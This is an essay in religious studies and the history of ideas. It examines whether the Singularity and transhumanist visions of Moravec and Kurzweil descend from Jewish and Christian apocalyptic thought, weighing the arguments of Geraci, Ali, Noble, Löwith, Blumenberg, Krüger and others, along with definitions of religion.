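Paul tells the Corinthians that "flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God", so the dead will rise with imperishable bodies and the living will change too. In 2 Baruch, the righteous become like the angels and equal to the stars.

Moravec describes the equivalent change as a surgical operation on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain, scans the top few millimetres, and writes a program that imitates that layer of tissue. The patient can press a button to switch briefly to the simulated layer and check that nothing feels different. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells, and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. The abandoned body dies, and the patient's eyes open in "a shiny new body of the style, color,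 and material of your choice". The uploaded mind can run a thousand times faster, travel between planets as a laser beam, and store copies of itself in scattered places so that permanent death becomes very unlikely. Kurzweil does not think a physical body is always necessary, and Geraci quotes him as writing that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

This is Geraci's best parallel because it is specific. Many movements promise a better world, but few say people must exchange flesh for another kind of body before they can live in it. Paul and Moravec must also both explain why the person with the new body should count as the one who had the old body. Paul compares the two bodies to a seed and the plant that grows from it. Moravec imagines the patient staying conscious throughout the procedure, so that the train of thought never breaks.

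Moravec's account resembles Paul's less after the operation. Paul promises that mortal people will put on immortality, whereas Moravec's patient edits out boredom, enlarges their memory and trades recollections with others, until "life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning". In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec says that uploaded people would at first need at least the illusion of a body, since people in sensory-deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after twelve hours. Competition would tempt them to discard even that illusion, and the resulting bodiless mind could no longer be considered human. Moravec's new bodies would therefore let people escape death, but perhaps not remain themselves for long.

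### Paradise first, then the Mind Fire

Revelation ends in two stages, first Christ's thousand-year reign on Earth and then the New Jerusalem. In 4 Ezra, the Messiah reigns for four hundred years, and then he and everyone else die. The world returns to its original silence for seven days before the new age begins.

Moravec's future also has two stages. First, robots take over the work and people live comfortably on what the machines produce. "I really see no alternative but retirement," he told the artist Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. *Robot* calls this life a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden. The second stage is what Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", the spread of thinking machinery across the cosmos. In *The Senses Have No Future*, the rather backward robots that guard Earth are helpless against it, and people survive, if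 at all, as simulations who may not notice that anything has happened.

Geraci and Robinson say that the two-stage scheme of the apocalypses "shows obvious influence" here. The resemblance to 4 Ezra is striking, since in both cases biological humanity ends between the paradise and the new cosmos. But the influence is less obvious than they suggest. Any forecast in which robots spread from Earth across the galaxy will have an earthly stage before a cosmic one. Moravec also has an economic reason for the first stage, because he expects general-purpose robots to be cheaper and more versatile than older robots, and so to do a much wider range of jobs. And his first stage ends in the opposite way from Revelation's. In Moravec the fire is the attacker and it wins, whereas in Revelation fire from heaven destroys the attackers surrounding the holy city.

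Some of the likeness is deliberate. Geraci said on Hunger for Wholeness that Moravec, who was not a Christian, filled *Robot* with biblical allusions, probably on purpose. He added that Kurzweil, who has spoken to Unitarian Universalist communities, was more open about the parallel. Allusions show that an author knows the Bible and expects readers to recognize it, but not that the forecast depends on it. Moravec's calculations about the retina would give the same results without the Bible.

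### A handful of books

Geraci says that an apocalyptic theology "prevails" in recent popular science books on robotics and AI. His evidence for this claim about a whole genre is four principal books by Moravec and Kurzweil, with support from four other authors: Marvin Minsky, Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and, to a lesser extent, David Levy. Geraci notes that Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies behind, and that Levy does not make clear whether people will upload, become cyborgs or do neither. So two of the six authors do not clearly share the expectation of leaving the body behind, which is what makes the comparison distinctive. Kurzweil also took much of his picture from Moravec, so the two closest matches are not fully independent. Geraci gives no rule for choosing the books, so readers cannot tell how many popular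 works on robots have nothing apocalyptic in them.

The ancient texts in the comparison are also a selection. Geraci argues that Jewish and Christian apocalypses can be treated together because they are similar enough "to allow fruitful comparison", in a passage of his 2010 book quoted by the computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali. This is reasonable for a broad sketch, but having more ancient texts to choose from makes it easier to find a line that fits any given page of Moravec.

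Geraci also studied people who build robots. In a survey he promoted through a robotics website, 30 percent of enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, though they did not necessarily believe what they read. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He concludes that these claims do not affect the details of robotics research. His account therefore concerns a kind of popular writing, mostly American, which he contrasts with Japan, where robots have found a place in Buddhist and Shinto thought.

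### Would Marxism pass?

If the four features are a good test for apocalyptic thinking, they should exclude things that are not apocalyptic. Marxism is a natural test case because it rejects religion but promises a transformed world.

Marxism has a divided world. The *Communist Manifesto* (1848) describes society as splitting into "two great hostile camps", the bourgeoisie and the proletariat. This division is closer to the ancient pattern than Moravec's division of mind from body, because it sets the oppressed against their oppressors. Alienation is Marx's own term for the condition of workers whose labour and its products belong to somebody else. The new world is the classless society that follows a revolution. In his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx expects this society to have a first phase, in which people receive goods according to the work they do, and a higher phase,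 in which they receive them according to need. Marxism lacks only the purified bodies, since workers under communism would still grow old and die.

Marxism has three of the four features, but this need not count against Geraci's argument, because some scholars think Marxism does owe something to Christian prophecy. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, for example, finds in Marxism the threefold pattern of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages. The campaign to eradicate smallpox is a stricter test, since hardly anybody would call it apocalyptic. Yet a determined reader could find all four features in it: a struggle between health and disease, suffering in the present, a future world free of smallpox, and bodies made immune by vaccination.

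Calling smallpox vaccination apocalyptic would stretch every term, since a world without smallpox is the same world with one disease fewer. But the terms must also stretch to fit Moravec, whose dualism is not moral and whose new world still includes bankruptcy. He only partly meets the conditions if "dualistic" and "new world" mean what they mean in Revelation, and a much looser definition begins to fit vaccination too. The transformed body is the only feature that fits Moravec closely but fits neither Marxism nor vaccination.

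Longer lists do not solve this problem. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, starts from Geraci's article and lists six stages: a soiled state, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a divine or supernatural intervention, and a utopia. But Thelot allows the intervention to be secular, so humans can fill the role of God, as when scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid.

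The four features are also not independent. Anyone who thinks a mind is software that could run on better hardware will naturally find the present hardware limiting, want to leave it, and imagine a new body and a place to live afterwards. One idea about minds produces all four matches, so they should count for less than four separate coincidences would.

Geraci's discussion contains a better criterion than some of those on the list: whether believers think the outcome is inevitable. Geraci points out that the ancient writers thought God had preordained the end, and that Moravec and Kurzweil think technology will inevitably bring it about. De Garis even suggests that the rise of supremely intelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics. The staff of the smallpox campaign, by contrast, knew that it could fail, so this criterion separates their project from a prophecy. It would again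 include Marxism, though, at least in the versions that treat revolution as a law of history.

### Ali on race and empire

Ali, who teaches at the Open University in Britain, accepts that Moravec and Kurzweil draw on Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. He objects that Geraci covers only religion, although European ideas of religion and race developed together. In his 2010 book, Geraci recommends studying how texts connect with class, gender, ethnicity and other parts of social life, but says he will leave most of these aside. Ali found only two references to race in the works he consulted. He also asks who "we" are in Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns".

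Ali thinks the omission matters most for the purified body. Geraci says Apocalyptic AI purifies the body of its humanness. Ali replies that a human body has skin, one of the main markers of race, so a story about discarding bodies cannot be neutral about whose bodies count. Geraci borrows a definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, but he does not ask which people Europeans classed as subhuman.

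Ali also complains that Geraci leaves out Islam as an enemy. Medieval Christians defined themselves partly by fighting Muslims, and they gave these opponents roles in their accounts of the apocalypse. Joachim identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who retook Jerusalem, as an Antichrist figure. Columbus, whose views derived from Joachim's, hoped to free Jerusalem from the infidels. Geraci cites a historian who discusses the war against the Antichrist but, according to Ali, never says who the Antichrist was supposed to be.

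In place of Geraci's account, Ali proposes "White Crisis", the anxiety that arises among white people when others challenge their dominance. He links it to "algorithmic racism", using the algorithm as a metaphor for a procedure that repeats itself with new terms, rather than referring to biased software. Europeans once ranked themselves as humans and others as subhumans, and now that more people have won recognition as human, the line moves up to separate transhumans from humans. On this view, Apocalyptic AI and talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) are a strategy for keeping white power in place, though perhaps only a rhetorical one.

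Ali's criticism of the omission is stronger than the explanation he offers instead. The medieval material fills a gap, and it bears directly on the ancient division between "us" and "them", for which Moravec has no obvious counterpart. But his evidence that racial anxiety contributes to the appeal of uploading is mainly a parallel between the two and the fact that the movement's members are overwhelmingly white, male and Western. Much the same was true of American and British computer scientists when Moravec and Kurzweil were writing, so almost any belief that spread among them would have had similar followers. Ali claims only a "contribution rather than causation", but even that needs better evidence, such as a finding that enthusiasm for uploading rises with racial anxiety, or statements by its advocates that mention such anxiety among their reasons.

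Geraci did not defend himself. In their introduction to the symposium that included Ali's article, he and Robinson called it a "powerful remonstrance" and said that it revealed the "vital importance of critical race theory to our field". In some later writing Geraci moves closer to Ali's position, though he doesn't present this as a reply. He opens *Religion among Robots* by saying that the study of religion "arose as a tool of empire". In his 2022 book, he says that apocalyptic thinking permeated medieval Europe "especially as Europeans engaged with Muslims". But in the same pages he still explains Apocalyptic AI through a divided world, the alienation of those who live in it, and their hope of a new one.

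## Did the Singularity idea descend from Christianity?

The four features that Geraci attributes to both the ancient apocalypses and the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil do not by themselves show that the idea of the Singularity descends from that of the Kingdom of God. For that, a chain of people must have passed the idea on, and several scholars have proposed such a chain.

### Noble's thousand years

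In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble, a historian of American engineering, proposed the longest line of descent from Christianity. He argued that technology and religion in the West had grown up together and had never separated. He wrote in his introduction that he meant this "literally and historically" (quoted in The Frailest Thing, *The Religion of Technology*, 2011).

Noble begins in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who gave the crafts a new religious meaning at the court of Charlemagne's grandson Charles the Bald. Felix Stalder's review, *The Religion of Technology*, explains that Erigena taught that the mechanical arts belonged to Adam's original likeness to God and that the Fall had obscured them, so anyone who practised them was recovering something Adam had lost. Christians had until then sought God by withdrawing from the world, and now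 they could also seek him by mastering nature. Noble traces this idea through medieval brotherhoods to Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton, and on to Protestant America, where people took each advance in technology as evidence of progress towards perfection.

In the second half of the book, Noble looks for the same motive in atomic weapons, space travel, AI and genetic engineering. He has good material on space, such as Buzz Aldrin, a Presbyterian Sunday-school teacher, taking communion after landing on the Moon. On AI, Noble discusses figures from the logician George Boole to Moravec, and The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* credits him with anticipating the Singularity movement. He also found that John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all believed they were descended from Rabbi Loew of Prague, who in legend brought a clay man, the golem, to life.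 But the golem legend is Jewish, promises nobody immortality and doesn't involve the end of the world, so it is little evidence that the Singularity idea descended from Christianity.

Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, thinks Noble has the order backwards. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, he suggests that people already wanted better tools and then justified them in their culture's terms. In a Christian culture, inventors who didn't offer a religious justification risked being accused of worldliness or even magic. Barnes points out that the horse collar and advances in windmills and glass-making came before Joachim of Fiore, whom he treats as Noble's first major case. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Noble starts with Erigena, three centuries before Joachim.

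Barnes also complains that Noble gives readers no way to tell what proportion of engineers and astronauts connected their work with their faith. This complaint is harder to answer. Aldrin's communion shows that a religious man went to the Moon, but the officially atheist Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit eight years earlier. Stalder adds that Noble treats all kinds of Christianity as the same and ignores the sociologist Max Weber, who had traced different economic habits to different churches.

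Noble's claim is also too broad to settle where the Singularity idea came from. If all Western technology has a religious origin, that origin doesn't explain why the Singularity in particular resembles the last days.

### From Bacon to the Extropians

John Bozeman's chapter *Technological Millenarianism in the United States*, also from 1997, covers a shorter period. According to Crockford, who draws on it heavily, Bozeman called eugenics a millennial movement because it aimed to create the Kingdom of God through superior breeding. He then discussed cryonics (freezing corpses for later revival) and "quasi-religious groups" that expected technology to save them. He wrote about the intelligence explosion years before Kurzweil made it famous.

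The Oneida Community supports Bozeman's argument because the same people held the religious beliefs and ran the breeding programme. But science also influenced religion there. The community's founder, Noyes, had read Darwin and Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, and cited them to defend the programme. A series of similar movements also does not show that one descended from another. For example, Robert Ettinger, who popularized cryonics in the 1960s, got the idea from a science-fiction story he had read as a boy.

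Hughes traces a more detailed lineage, which begins in earnest with Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), a novel about an island whose scientists work on "the prolongation of life" and on making new species. In 1769 the French philosopher Denis Diderot imagined taking brains apart and putting them back together later. In 1795 the Marquis de Condorcet proposed that reason would eventually end death as well as oppression. Hughes then lists the eugenicists, followed by two British Marxist scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Haldane predicted in *Daedalus* (1923) that people would one day choose their own genetic traits, and Bernal expected them to colonize space in modified bodies, with their brains linked to machines. The lineage continues through the New York futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, who called himself FM-2030, to Max More's Extropians in the late 1980s.

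Some of these writers certainly knew the earlier ones. Condorcet wrote a commentary on *New Atlantis*. Bernal had been a devout Catholic as a boy in Ireland, and he named his book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) after the traditional Christian list of the soul's enemies. But Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, calls this ancestry a constructed tradition. He objects that transhumanists, including Hughes, drew it up for a movement that already existed, without solid evidence that the supposed forerunners had shaped it.

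This lineage also leads mainly to the less religious part of transhumanism. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) distinguishes two strands. She considers the one concerned with improving people now straightforwardly secular, but finds the one that hopes for immortality in computers "saturated with religious themes". Bacon, Condorcet and Haldane wrote about health, long life and heredity and did not predict that machines would outthink people, so they are plausible ancestors of the secular strand.

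The Singularity prediction has a shorter and better-documented link to Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion than to Christianity. Kurzweil and Vinge both cite the paper, and its argument does not depend on any religious idea.

### Huxley, Fedorov and Teilhard

Julian Huxley, a British biologist and friend of Haldane, openly tried to keep religion but remove the supernatural from it, a plan he set out in *Religion Without Revelation* (1927). He later proposed the name "transhumanism" for a belief in "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Hughes dates the word to the 1920s, though he quotes it from a 1957 text. O'Gieblyn's *God in the Machine* (2017) quotes it from a 1951 lecture.

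Transhumanists have read Huxley, and Bostrom includes him in a history of the movement, but it is less clear that Huxley inspired them. FM-2030 used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, someone on the way to being posthuman, which is not quite Huxley's sense. O'Gieblyn, an American essayist, traces the word back to an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, in which the poet's flesh changes as he rises through heaven. The word's origin does not show that the idea also came from Dante, since someone like Kurzweil could want a better body without having read him.

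Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Russian Orthodox thinker who worked as a librarian in Moscow. He believed that death was humanity's common enemy, and that people had a duty to abolish it and then resurrect everyone who had ever died. According to Boing Boing (2011), he also wanted to colonize the oceans and space, because the resurrected would overcrowd the world. In a passage O'Gieblyn quotes, he insisted that the resurrection would be "not of miracle but of knowledge and common labour".

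The novelist Charles Stross called Fedorov one of the "taproots of Extropian thought" in a blog post. A reader in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a rationalist forum discussion that reproduces the post, suspected guilt by association. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* reports that many transhumanists regard Fedorov as their "founding saint".

The dates suggest that English-speaking transhumanists adopted Fedorov as a precursor after their movement was founded. The main English selection of his writings came out in 1990, two years after Moravec's *Mind Children*. The novelist Nader Elhefnawy (2020) had read Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge, but writes that he found Fedorov hard to learn about in English and needed a specialist's help. Cannon (2007), a Mormon transhumanist, presents Fedorov as a precursor in the post *Resurrecting Nikolai Fyodorovich Fyodorov* and mentions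 a recent magazine article about him. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, an academic study, calls him a "minor though recurring genealogical reference" in debates about the technological future, which seems about right.

In Russia, the plan of Fedorov, a Christian thinker, did influence a technological movement. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of rocket theory, met Fedorov as a young man at the library. The historian Asif Siddiqi told Atlas Obscura that Fedorov's ideas were "deeply embedded" in many of Tsiolkovsky's technical writings, which shaped the Soviet space programme. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein has found Fedorov's influence among Russian transhumanists today. There is little sign, however, that the Californians got their ideas from him.

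Teilhard is the strongest candidate for a Christian ancestor of the Singularity idea. He was a Jesuit who expected evolution to end in union with God at the Omega Point. He thought evolution had produced matter, then life, then mind, and that minds would eventually converge. O'Gieblyn says he expected a global network of machines to help bring this about through an "intelligence explosion". But Good coined that phrase, and it makes Teilhard sound closer to Vinge than he was. Teilhard was writing about human minds drawing together rather than machines designing better machines.

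Huxley knew Teilhard well and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. In *Virtual Immortality* (published in German in 2004 and in English in 2021), Krüger emphasizes another reader of Teilhard, the American physicist Frank Tipler. In 1986 Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow drew on Teilhard for their account of the final state of the universe. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler identified that state with God and predicted that computers in the far future would resurrect the dead. According to Krüger, Kurzweil adopted Tipler's idea that intelligence will fill the cosmos and thereby bring God about. If so, a Christian vision of the end passed from Teilhard, a priest, to Kurzweil through Tipler.

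### Löwith and Blumenberg

Even a complete line of descent from Christianity to the Singularity idea would not settle whether a religious idea remains religious when unbelievers take it over. German philosophers argued about this for decades after the Second World War.

Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian hope. He traced this history backwards, from Marx and Condorcet to Joachim, Augustine and the Bible. On his account, the Greeks thought history moved in cycles, and only Jews and Christians expected it to have a goal. Modern thinkers still expected one after they gave up the God who had set it. He thought this expectation was no longer justified, because the record of wars and empires does not show that history is leading anywhere.

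Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularization" originally meant the state's seizure of church property, and Blumenberg asked scholars to prove their case as they would prove a theft, by identifying the property and showing that it belonged to the church and that somebody took it. He thought the claim that progress is secularized eschatology failed this test. In Christian eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas progress continues a process already under way. Early modern writers had also based their model of progress on particular successes, such as astronomers' slow accumulation of observations, rather than on sermons about the last days.

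Blumenberg still had to explain why some theories of progress sound so much like theology. He argued that Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for. People kept asking after they stopped trusting the Christian answer, and philosophers felt obliged to answer with the ideas they had. They stretched the modest idea that knowledge accumulates into a law of all history. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation" because a new idea fills the position that an old one left empty.

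Löwith's argument has some force against Kurzweil, who writes of the universe's "destiny", which a trend in computer prices cannot establish. Blumenberg explains more of what Kurzweil does. Kurzweil starts with measurements of computing power, which do not come from scripture, and extends an existing trend. He then uses the trend to say what the universe is for, although building faster chips does not require an answer to that question. On this reading, he inherited the question from Christianity and worked out his own answer. Vinge inherited less. His Singularity is a sharp break, as in eschatology, but people cause it from within history, and he declines to say what it is for.

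Krüger also objects on historical grounds to the sharp line both philosophers drew between progress and providence. Löwith relied mainly on French thinkers who disliked the church, but in Britain and America people who believed in progress usually believed in providence too. Joseph Priestley, a chemist and minister, thought God had planned scientific progress and would complete human happiness at the end of time. Krüger argues that salvation drove American Christians' belief in progress, so they did not exchange the history of salvation for progress. Pucheu, in *Networks, Cryptography, and the Next World to Come*, finds that Americans have attached hopes about the last days to communication networks since the nineteenth century. Vox, in *The Death Wish of Humanity*, a history of American ideas about the end of the world, concludes that religious and scientific versions of these ideas grew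 more compatible during the twentieth century.

Kurzweil is an American writing mainly for Americans, so this background makes it more likely that he absorbed some Christian ideas without noticing, but it does not show that he did. Other American engineers of his generation had the same background, and most never predicted a Singularity.

In a 2024 article in *Religion*, Krüger stops trying to choose between continuity and a clean break. He borrows the idea of "multiple temporalities", in which people in a modern society live with several accounts of historical time at once and define each by contrast with the others. Transhumanists who insist that their forecasts are purely scientific and theologians who dismiss transhumanism as a counterfeit of faith both need a sharp boundary between science and religion. This describes the quarrel well, but it does not explain where Kurzweil got his ideas.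 On that question, Krüger treats the influence of Christian beliefs about the last days as beyond doubt, but he infers it from the likeness between the two stories, since in both people overcome ageing, illness and death.

### What would count as evidence of borrowing?

When two manuscripts share an odd mistake, scholars infer that one scribe probably copied from the other or that both used the same source. A shared correct reading is weaker evidence of copying, because both scribes may simply have got it right. By the same reasoning, a similarity between the Singularity idea and Christian teaching is good evidence of borrowing only if an independent writer would have been unlikely to come up with it.

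Most of the similarities fail this test. Almost anyone might object to death. Krüger notes that Kurzweil's first epochs follow Teilhard's order of matter, life and mind, but that is the order in which those things appeared. The end of Kurzweil's account is stronger evidence of influence, because many people might predict very intelligent machines, but few would go on to say that the whole universe will wake up and come to resemble God. Teilhard and Tipler had said something close to this before him.

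O'Gieblyn also compares transhumanists' dispute over whether an upload needs a body with early Christians' dispute over whether the dead would rise in the flesh or only in spirit. She finds it ironic that transhumanists argue "as though they were the first to consider" such questions. Their ignorance suggests that they did not learn the problem from theologians. It arises for anyone who promises people life after bodily death, because they must then say what sort of body, if any, those people will have.

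### Japan and India

Another way to test whether the idea descended from Christianity is to look at a country with few Christians, as Geraci does with Japan. In Shinto, *kami*, a sacred power, can inhabit rocks, trees and manufactured things, so a robot can have a spirit too. When factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed a ceremony, and workers brought flowers. In 1928, some people prayed to a golden automaton that the biologist Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the "buddha-nature", the potential to become a buddha. Geraci warns against making too much of this remark. In Mori's Buddhism everything has that nature, and Mori has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever become conscious.

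Geraci's Japanese examples establish his conclusion that Apocalyptic AI is not the only way to think about robots. He also concludes that religion directly affects how a culture makes and receives technology, which is harder to show from two countries that differ in so many other ways. The Pentagon paid for much American research in AI, for example, while Japanese companies were building robots for factories and Japanese children were growing up with the friendly robot hero Astro Boy. The comparison is also uneven, because Geraci sets a few American authors' forecasts of superhuman minds beside Japanese attitudes to robots that weld cars. Japanese artists have also imagined minds that leave their bodies for a computer network, as in the manga *Ghost in the Shell* (1989).

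India might have provided a better test, because Hindu tradition describes repeating ages of the world. Geraci did fieldwork among scientists and engineers in Bangalore for *Temples of Modernity* (2018). He found that Hindu ritual persisted in elite laboratories and that transhumanist ideas had begun to circulate there. People can evidently take up these ideas without a Christian upbringing. But Indian engineers can read Kurzweil in English, so their interest is evidence of how the Singularity idea spread, not of where it began.

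In his later book on India and the United States, Geraci plainly claims that the idea descended from Christianity. In the extract published as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, he writes that researchers in robotics and AI "adopted that perspective" from American Christians and merged it with the technologies of science fiction. Because this is a claim about particular people, it needs evidence of what they read or heard. In the same pages, Geraci gives a reason to doubt that they needed to learn this from Christians. He says that believing evil rules the world is "predictable thanks to human psychology", because people pay more attention to bad things than to good. His *There and Back Again* suggests a more likely channel than preaching, arguing that novels such as Stross's *Accelerando* make uploading and the Singularity seem normal to their readers. Stross and Doctorow learned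 about the Singularity from its enthusiasts, however, so their novels can explain how the idea spread after about 2000 but not how it began.

### What believers grew up with

If the Singularity appeals to people because they absorbed Christian hopes as children, then believers should be more likely than similar people to have had a religious upbringing. The available survey does not test this, because its results describe respondents' beliefs as adults, not how they were raised. The World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members, surveyed them in 2007. Hughes reports that two-thirds of respondents called themselves atheist, agnostic, secular humanist or nontheist, 8 percent Christian and 4 percent Buddhist. More than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment and not from God.

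No published survey seems to have compared the childhood religion of Singularitarians with that of programmers who have no interest in the Singularity. Without that comparison, even a large number of former Christians among Singularitarians would prove little, because most Americans born in the twentieth century had Christian parents.

The childhoods of the two best-known singularitarians do not suggest a Christian apocalyptic source, since neither man is likely to have learned about the Rapture at home. Kurzweil's parents, Jewish refugees from Austria, raised him in a Unitarian church, where he studied many religions. Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. A religious source remains possible, because Judaism has its own hopes of a messiah and a resurrection.

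O'Gieblyn's memoir is evidence that Christianity and the Singularity can appeal to the same person. At Bible school she studied a theology that divides history into "dispensations", stages in which God reveals his truth, the last of which is Christ's kingdom on Earth. She left, lost her faith, and was working nights as a cocktail waitress in Chicago in 2006 when a bartender lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil also divided history into stages, and he placed the present just before the last one. She carried the book everywhere but hid it in public. Months later she was searching her old study Bible for signs of the "cybernetic revolution" and wondering whether she could pray to whoever was running the universe as a computer simulation.

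She writes that transhumanism "promises to restore, through science, the transcendent hopes that science itself has obliterated", which explains very well why she wanted the book to be true. But her experience as a reader doesn't show that the idea's authors took it from Christianity. A former evangelical may recognize the Rapture in Kurzweil whether or not he had it in mind.

### Fear of death as a rival explanation

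People everywhere fear death and hope that something will save them, so perhaps they invent similar stories without borrowing. Hughes takes this view, even though he traces a long lineage for the Singularity idea. He calls the desire to transform human life "transcultural" and thinks religion was merely the first way people had to express it. Gilgamesh, the hero of a Mesopotamian epic far older than the Book of Revelation, searches for immortality. A Buddhist text predicts a coming Buddha's kingdom without war or want, where people will live for 80,000 years. If Hughes is right, Christianity is more likely to share an origin with the Singularity idea than to be its source.

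This explains the wish to escape death more easily than the expectation that history will soon end. Gilgamesh fails to escape death and goes home to Uruk, and history continues. The Buddhist kingdom lies far in the future. *From Nebuchadnezzar to Negroponte*, an essay on the history of millennialism, attributes the common claim that millenarianism is universal to "western ethnocentrists". That is too dismissive, since rebels in imperial China announced more than once that the next Buddha had arrived to transform the world. Still, most people who have feared death have not expected history to end in their lifetimes.

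Singularitarians could have got their deadline from Christianity, but they could also have got it by combining Good's argument, which implies a sudden break, with an estimate of when the first ultraintelligent machine will arrive. Someone who had never heard of Revelation could reach the same conclusion, and fear of death would be enough to make them welcome the idea that the machines might cure old age. But neither Good's argument nor the fear of death is a reason to expect the universe to become God. Teilhard's influence is the better explanation for that part of Kurzweil's story.

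## Is transhumanism a religion?

Even if Kurzweil took his idea of a waking universe from a Jesuit, that alone would not make the idea religious. Astronomy developed alongside astrology, but astronomers no longer practice astrology. Scholars who ask whether such beliefs amount to a religion usually consider transhumanism as a whole, which includes people who want better medicines but have no interest in a Singularity. These scholars disagree mainly because they define religion differently.

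A *substantive* definition identifies religion by its content, usually belief in gods or the supernatural. A *functional* definition identifies it by what it does for people, such as giving them meaning, community and hope. Substantive definitions can be too narrow, since some forms of Buddhism have no creator god, while functional ones can be too broad, since people also find meaning and community in politics, music and sport.

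### Belief in a god

In *Transcending the Animal* (2005), the philosopher Patrick Hopkins tests transhumanism against several definitions of religion. The strictest comes from the Victorian theologian James Martineau, who defined religion as belief in an ever-living God, "a divine Mind and Will ruling the universe" that has moral relations with humanity. Transhumanism clearly does not meet this definition, because it does not require belief in such a God. Individual transhumanists may believe in one, but most members of the World Transhumanist Association did not.

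The closest thing transhumanists have to gods is the very powerful minds that some of them expect. Gregory Jordan's *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion* (2006) suggests that these beings would be "supernatural" in the sense of having the greatest powers possible in nature. That changes the meaning of the word, because Martineau's God made nature and does not have to work within it. These minds also do not exist yet, and someone who thinks there is no god now but may be one later is still an atheist. Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, recalls that his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, liked to say there was no God but that he "never said there wouldn’t be one in the future".

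Jordan uses a test that is easier to meet than a single requirement, a list of nine features from an encyclopedia of religion: gods, a distinction between sacred and profane things, rituals, a divinely approved moral code, religious feelings, prayer, a world view, a way of life based on it, and a group that shares all this. He wants transhumanists to found religions, so he has reason to apply the list generously. Yet he concedes that transhumanism has no sacred objects, rituals, divinely approved morality or prayer, and only the loosest kind of group. It does better on world view and on feelings such as awe. He also admits that nobody knows how many of the nine features a religion needs, so the list can show how much transhumanism resembles Christianity or Islam but cannot settle whether it is a religion.

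### Chidester's "authentic fake"

Geraci gets a different answer using a definition from David Chidester, a historian of religions, who defines religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanists have ideas about the superhuman, and when they argue over whether an uploaded person is still the same person, they are negotiating what it means to be human. Geraci does not say what counts as the subhuman. Animals are probably the best candidate, since many transhumanists resent being, as Hopkins puts it, "nothing more than" smart animals.

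Transhumanism therefore meets Chidester's definition of religion, but so does opposition to it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic enhancement on non-religious grounds, arguing that it could change how human beings understand themselves as a species. He too is working out what it means to be human. Chidester's definition identifies what the two sides are arguing about, but if it counts both as religious, it does not show that transhumanists have a religious commitment that Habermas lacks.

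Geraci also borrows Chidester's term "authentic fake", which means a fraudulent set of practices that still serves real religious functions, such as building communities or giving people a sense of transcendence. He calls the Apocalyptic AI strand of transhumanism a clear example. Whether it serves these functions depends on how it affects members' lives, but his article supports the claim mainly by describing the groups' beliefs and practices, not by measuring what members get from them. "Fake" is also an odd word for groups that, as Geraci reports, generally call themselves "philosophical" and "scientific", since they are not passing themselves off as a religion. He also can't base the charge of fraud on false forecasts, because he leaves open whether the forecasts are plausible.

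### Amarasingam's new religious movement

In 2008 Amarnath Amarasingam argued that futurology, by which he meant forecasting in Kurzweil's style, is a new religious movement. Sociologists use this neutral term for recently founded religious groups that people often call cults. Amarasingam assumed the forecasts would come true so that he could ask how futurology would compete with older religions. Tirosh-Samuelson quotes his five criteria for a new religious movement and thinks transhumanism meets them, especially the part whose followers look forward to immortality in computers.

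On this account, new religious movements focus on the needs of individual members. Kurzweil fits this description because he takes many pills every day in the hope of living until the Singularity and advises others on how to live that long. Other transhumanists fit it less well. Yudkowsky held that a Singularity must be for all of humanity, and Hughes campaigns for universal access to enhancement.

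The movements also claim esoteric knowledge that people have lost, suppressed or only just discovered. Kurzweil claims to have discovered a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. But he published it in bestsellers, with graphs that readers can check. A definition of esoteric knowledge that includes anything new would also include genetics in 1900.

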